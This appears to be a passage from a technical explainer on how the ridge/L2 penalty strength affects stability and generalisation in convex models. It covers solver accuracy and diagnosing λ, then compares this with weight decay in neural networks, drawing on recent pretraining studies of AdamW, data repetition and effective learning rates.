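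A fixed alpha can be a good choice, even though its worst-case guarantee does not improve with n. For a ridge problem with an evenly spread signal, the best λ is σ²d/(nr²), which corresponds to alpha = σ²d/r² at every sample size. The worst-case rule instead requires alpha to grow as √n. Validation can find the right value without assuming either rule, but the learner should repeat it when the data set grows substantially.

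The convention also affects the final refit. Each fit in five-fold cross-validation uses 80% of the examples, so with alpha fixed, λ is 25% higher in these fits than in the refit. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) instead scales the penalty added to the summed loss with the number of training examples, which keeps λ the same in both. The 25% mismatch weakens the worst-case guarantee by at most 2.5%, so either choice is reasonable.

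Most of scikit-learn's solvers leave the intercept unpenalised, but liblinear treats it as the weight on a constant feature and penalises it, as in the remedy described earlier for SVMs. This can distort predictions when the classes are unbalanced, though increasing the value of the constant feature reduces the effect. Version 1.10 deprecates liblinear too.

### How accurate the solver has to be

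As noted earlier, weights whose objective is within Δ of the minimum are within √(2Δ/λ) of the exact solution. On two training sets that differ in one example, the solver's errors could point in opposite directions, so the stability bound becomes

2L²/(λn) + 2L√(2Δ/λ).

The solver's term equals the bound for the exact solution at Δ = L²/(2λn²). With L = 1, n = 10,000 and λ = 0.02, this Δ is 0.00000025, and the total bound is 0.02 instead of the exact solution's 0.01. At Δ = 0.0001, the solver's term is 0.2, twenty times the bound for the exact solution. *Black-Box Uniform Stability for Non-Euclidean Empirical Risk Minimization* (Vary, Martínez-Rubio and Rebeschini, 2024) allows a larger Δ of 8L²/(λn²), here 0.000004, and guarantees stability of 12L²/(λn), here 0.06.

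Avetisyan and colleagues derive the required accuracy from a target excess risk ε. The table uses ε = 0.02 and L = B = 1, with a curvature of 0.02 in the last two rows.

| Setting | Sufficient accuracy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence over all weights | ε/2 | 0.01 |
| Loss already strongly convex with curvature μ | με²/(8L²) | 0.000001 |
| Convex loss with penalty λ = ε/B² | ε³/(128L²B²) | 0.00000006 |

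The first row allows a rough solution, but for general losses it requires a sample size that grows with the number of weights. The last row has the same form as the stability calculation. If λ = ε/B² and n = 4L²B²/ε², then L²/(2λn²) equals ε³/(32L²B²). The last row differs from this by a factor of four, which comes from conservative constants in the paper's proof. Because both scale with ε³, halving the target error requires a solution eight times as accurate.

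The number of steps needed to make Δ this small depends on the loss. For a loss with corners, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy cite a guarantee for projected gradient descent of Δ ≤ 4L²/(λT) after T steps. Guaranteeing Δ ≤ L²/(2λn²) then takes 8n² steps, or 800 million for 10,000 examples. For logistic loss with κ = 1, their bound for smooth losses gives about 300 steps, ignoring a constant. For smooth losses, the strict requirement on Δ applies only when nothing is known about the solver except its final accuracy. Penalised gradient descent doesn't have to meet it, because the earlier stability bound holds after any number of steps.

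Solvers cannot compute Δ directly, but they can compute the gradient. If the gradient's length is at most g, the weights are within g/λ of the minimiser. Choosing g = L/n then at most doubles the stability bound. For 10,000 examples and L = 1, this gives g = 0.0001, which is also the default tolerance in scikit-learn. But the tolerance does not always refer to the gradient's length. In *Ridge*, the conjugate-gradient solver applies it to the norm of the residuals, and the SAG solver applies it to the relative change in the weights. The Cholesky and singular-value solvers ignore it because they compute the solution directly. One check is to reduce the tolerance tenfold and see whether the weights or the chosen λ change.

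### Signs that λ is too small or too large

If λ is too small, the validation error is well above the training error, the scores vary widely between folds, and the weights change when the learner resamples the data. If λ is too large, the training and validation errors are both high and close together. As λ grows further, both approach the loss of a model with zero weights, which is 1 for hinge loss and about 0.69 for logistic loss.

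The average loss varies across folds even if every fold produces the same model. For a loss between 0 and 1, its standard error on a fold of 100 examples can be 0.05. Comparing two strengths on the same folds removes much of this noise.

Stable weights alone don't show that λ is well chosen. For a ridge regression with 1,000 examples and noise variance 1, the table shows how much the weight in a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 varies when the labels are redrawn, and how much of the true weight remains on average.

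| λ | Standard deviation of the weight | Share of the true weight kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.31 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.003 | 1% |

Validation may not detect the instability in the first row. A weight's squared error contributes to prediction error in proportion to the corresponding eigenvalue, so a standard deviation of 0.31 adds only about 0.001 to the test error. The instability therefore does little harm to prediction, but it matters to anyone who wants to interpret the weights. *Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (2025) warns that when estimates are unstable, particularly in nonlinear models, cross-validation can choose a poor penalty for estimating parameters. It proposes choosing λ using an approximation to the mean squared error of the parameters instead.

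A high training error can come from too strong a penalty, but also from noisy labels or uninformative features. If refitting with a smaller λ lowers the validation error, the penalty was too strong. If it lowers only the training error, the weaker penalty is fitting noise.

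## How much of this carries over to weight decay in neural networks?

The stability theorem applies to a neural network only if training adjusts just the final linear layer. When training adjusts the whole network, the loss is no longer convex and the proof fails. Experiments on language models still show a trade-off like the one in the convex case when training repeats a small data set many times. But weight decay, the usual form of the penalty in deep learning, also changes the relative size of the training steps, which accounts for many of its effects.

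### Where the proof fails

The proof needs the whole objective to be strongly convex. A network's training loss curves downward in some directions, which cancels part of the curvature that the penalty adds. Suppose this downward curvature never exceeds ρ, so that adding (ρ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss would make it convex. A penalty with λ above ρ then makes the objective (λ − ρ)-strongly convex, and the same proof gives a stability bound of

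2L²/((λ − ρ)n).

With L = 1, n = 10,000 and λ = 0.02, the bound is 0.01 for a convex loss and 0.02 for a loss with ρ = 0.01.

A network with only two weights shows why this is no way out. It multiplies its input by u and the result by v, so its prediction is uvx. If every training example is x = 1, y = 1, the objective is

½(uv − 1)² + (λ/2)(u² + v²).

For λ below 1, this objective has two separate minimisers, u = v = √(1 − λ) and u = v = −√(1 − λ), whereas a strongly convex function can have only one. Halfway between them, at zero, the training loss has a downward curvature of 1, so the objective is strongly convex there only if λ is above 1. But when λ is at least 1, the only minimiser is u = v = 0, and the network predicts zero for every input. Even then, no λ makes the objective convex everywhere, because at u = t, v = −t, the training loss has a downward curvature of 1 + t² in the direction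 that raises both weights equally, which exceeds λ once t is large enough.

The two minimisers make the same prediction, so the predictions could still be stable even though the weights are not. They are stable here, but not because of the penalty. Among all pairs of weights with product p, the smallest value of (u² + v²)/2 is |p|. If the labels average ȳ, the best prediction at x = 1 therefore minimises

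½(p − ȳ)² + λ|p|.

The L2 penalty on the weights becomes an L1 penalty on the prediction. When ȳ is positive, the network therefore predicts ȳ − λ, or zero if λ is larger than ȳ. The table compares this network with a single-weight linear model. All 100 examples start with label 1, and one label then changes to 0.

| λ | Network's prediction | Change in prediction | Linear model's prediction | Change in prediction |
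|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.0091 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.0067 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.0053 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

Until the fit disappears, a stronger penalty makes the network's fit worse without making its predictions any more stable.

If u and v are matrices, the same subtraction applies to the singular values of the target matrix, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its main directions. Directions with singular values below λ vanish from the fit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in trained networks. Stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank of the weight matrices, roughly the number of directions in which they act, and too much decay made their norms collapse.

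### A linear layer on fixed features

People often take a network trained on other data, freeze it, and train only a new final layer on its outputs. The outputs serve as fixed feature vectors, so training the layer with a convex loss is a convex problem. For two classes and logistic loss, the stability bound is 2κ²/(λn), as for any linear predictor. With more classes, cross-entropy loss is still convex and its Lipschitz constant is at most √2·κ, so the bound becomes 4κ²/(λn). For example, with outputs of norm at most 1, λ = 0.02 and 10,000 training examples, replacing one example changes the cross-entropy loss at any point by at most 0.02.

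The theorem applies exactly only if the features do not depend on the examples used to train the final layer. If they do, replacing one example can change every feature vector, and the penalty on the final layer does not limit that change. This can also happen with a frozen network if it was trained on some of those examples. One way to avoid the problem is to learn the features on one part of the data and the final layer on the rest. The n in the bound is then the number of examples used for the final layer.

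### AdamW and the L2 penalty

Most of the recent evidence comes from AdamW, a variant of Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. AdamW's decoupled weight decay shrinks all weights by the same fraction at each step, whereas an L2 penalty adds λw to the gradient, which Adam then rescales differently for each weight. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty changes the objective, its minimiser and Adam's running averages. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the two methods are identical.

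AdamW's decay coefficient, written c here, is therefore not the λ of the stability theorem. Even when AdamW trains only a final layer on fixed features, that layer does not generally converge to the L2-penalised minimiser, so the theorem does not cover it. Coefficients are also hard to compare between optimisers. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the best coefficient for a transformer trained with AdamW was 5.0, which was 5,000 times the best value for a simpler network trained with stochastic gradient descent. The two networks also differed in architecture, so the optimiser may not account for the whole difference.

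### Scarce data and strong decay

Weight decay in neural networks most closely resembles the convex trade-off when a large model trains repeatedly on little text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used 200 million tokens (words or word fragments) of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the text. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each model size.

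| Parameters | Best decay c | Learning rate η | Passes over the data | ηc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.0024 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.0048 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 | 0.0032 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 | 0.0032 |

With these settings, larger models always did better, much as tuned ridge regression has no double-descent peak. The best decay rose with the number of parameters and fell with the number of tokens, and it stayed near 0.8 when the ratio of parameters to tokens was fixed. The average-case formula for ridge regression, λ = σ²d/(nr²), also depends on the ratio of features to examples, d/n. But λ is proportional to that ratio, whereas the best decay rose only fourfold when the number of parameters rose about ninefold.

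Kim and colleagues also averaged the outputs of several models that differed only in random initialisation and data order. These ensembles usually performed best with half the weight decay that was best for a single model and twice as many passes over the data. The convex trade-off suggests the same adjustment, because averaging removes some of the random variation that the penalty would otherwise have to suppress.

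Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured both sides of the trade-off. They trained hundreds of language models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes and four strengths of decay. They kept the learning rate and other settings fixed. For each strength, they first fitted a formula to the loss after a single pass. They then added an overfitting term, which in its simplest version is

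P × (number of extra passes) × (parameters per unique token).

The table applies their fitted formulas to a model with 250 million parameters and eight passes over 100 million tokens. The middle column is the loss predicted if all 800 million tokens were new.

| Decay c | Overfitting coefficient P | Loss without overfitting | Overfitting term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 3.27 | 0.40 | 3.67 |
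| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 3.27 | 0.23 | 3.49 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 3.32 | 0.12 | 3.45 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 3.71 | 0.01 | 3.73 |

As in the convex case, stronger regularisation reduces overfitting, but beyond some strength the worse fit outweighs this benefit. The loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters also rises, from 1.84 at the weakest weight decay to 2.79 at the strongest.

The overfitting coefficient does not follow the inverse law. Increasing decay tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.0, cuts the coefficient only 3.3-fold, while increasing it threefold, from 1.0 to 3.0, cuts it almost ninefold. Over the full range, a thirtyfold increase cuts it 29-fold, so the endpoints alone are close to the inverse law.

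Lovelace and colleagues tested the formulas by training models of the recommended sizes. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 20.3 at a decay of 1.0 and 23.1 at 0.1. When every token was new, the stronger decay was worse at every compute budget. The best strength also depended on how scarce the data were. A decay of 1.0 began to outperform 0.5 at about 10¹⁸ operations with 100 million unique tokens, and at about 13 times as many operations with 400 million.

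In two other studies, the effect of weight decay also depended on how often the training data was repeated. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that more repetition required stronger decay, up to 1.6 for a model with only 30 million parameters. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), decay did not help models with a billion parameters when they were trained for one pass over 96 billion tokens. With 96 passes over one billion tokens, it improved the final results of diffusion models, which refine a passage in several rounds instead of writing it token by token.

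### Decay as a second learning rate

Weight decay can also lower the training loss. An L2 penalty cannot do this when the penalised loss is minimised exactly, whether or not the loss is convex. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters for about one pass over the data or less, and found that decay of 0.1 or 0.3 gave a lower final training loss than no decay. The gap between test and training loss was near zero even without decay, so there was hardly any overfitting to prevent.

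They traced the improvement to the effective learning rate, which for AdamW is the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights. Decay keeps the norm small, so each step changes the weights by a larger fraction. When they trained without decay but adjusted the learning rate to reproduce the effective learning rate of the run with decay, the two runs had matching losses throughout training. This required full numerical precision. In the lower-precision format common in practice, the run without decay diverged, so decay had the separate practical benefit of preventing divergence.

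Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, describe the balance behind this effect. AdamW's steps have a length roughly proportional to η, whatever the size of the gradient. If the steps are nearly perpendicular to the weights, each one adds an amount proportional to η² to the squared norm, while decay removes about 2ηc‖w‖². The norm settles where the two amounts are equal, so

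‖w‖ is proportional to √(η/c), and step length/‖w‖ is proportional to √(ηc).

Making decay a hundred times stronger therefore shrinks the norm to a tenth and makes the relative steps ten times as large. *Power Lines* (2025) gives another interpretation of the product ηc, in which the weights are a moving average of updates over roughly the last 1/(ηc) steps. For the largest model in the first table above, that is about 310 steps at the peak learning rate.

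In many layers of modern networks, a smaller norm cannot limit what the model computes. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) explains that normalisation layers rescale their inputs to a standard size, so multiplying a neighbouring weight matrix by a positive constant often leaves the loss almost unchanged. If the loss is exactly unchanged, an L2-penalised objective has no minimiser among non-zero weights, because halving the weights cuts their penalty to a quarter without changing the loss.

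Wen and colleagues therefore removed decay from most weight matrices and held their norms fixed instead. They tested this with the Muon optimiser on models with 1.2 billion parameters. AdamW would have needed 20–30% more tokens to reach the same loss, but about 10% more to match Muon with ordinary decay. So controlling the relative step size directly worked better than controlling it through decay.

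In *HyperTransfer*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed how to convert between training with weight decay and training at a fixed weight norm. They modified a GPT-2-style network so that rescaling its hidden weight matrices did not change the loss. They then proved that a fixed-norm run follows the same loss curve as a run with decay if both have the same starting weights, training batches, update directions and effective learning rates. In their experiments, the curves were nearly identical in both directions. The curves also matched closely in an ordinary network, but there the method computed gradients at weights rescaled to the original run's norm, so those matches do not show that the norm is irrelevant.

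Normalisation can also make the loss independent of the scale of the weights, in which case halving them doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature. Decay can therefore increase the curvature by shrinking the weights, whereas an L2 penalty on a convex loss adds the same curvature λ everywhere. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) found that stronger decay caused more frequent spikes in the training loss under five kinds of normalisation, so decay can make training less steady even when it reduces overfitting.

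The loss at the end of pretraining may also be a poor guide to the best strength of weight decay. Han, Bordt and colleagues found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) that models pretrained with stronger decay could perform better after further training on a new task, even if they had performed worse before it. The convex trade-off does not address this, because it concerns test loss on the original task.

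### Why the trade-offs look alike

The experiments with scarce data do not show that weight decay reduces overfitting by making the weights smaller. Lovelace and colleagues held the learning rate fixed, so raising decay from 0.1 to 1.0 would also make each update about 3.2 times as large relative to the weights once the norms settled. Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate, and their best values of ηc, the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient, do not rise steadily with model size. The product is only a third larger for the largest model than for the smallest, although the decay coefficient is four times as large. Their search changed decay by factors of two and the learning rate by factors of about three, so small differences in the product mean little.

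Experiments on image classifiers give more direct evidence against an explanation based on the norm alone. D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNets for many passes over the data with different initial learning rates. Some runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised objective, but had different test errors. In a strongly convex problem, all runs that reach the minimum end at the same weights and so have the same test error. D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the better results to noise in the training steps, which remains larger when weight decay is combined with a high learning rate.

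Yuan and colleagues proved the equivalence for any sequence of batches, including repeated ones. In layers where scale has no effect, decay must therefore reduce overfitting by changing the training steps, even if the resulting trade-off looks like the convex one. In other weights, such as the scaling factors in normalisation layers, a smaller norm can still limit the output, and the scarce-data experiments do not separate this effect from that of the changed steps.
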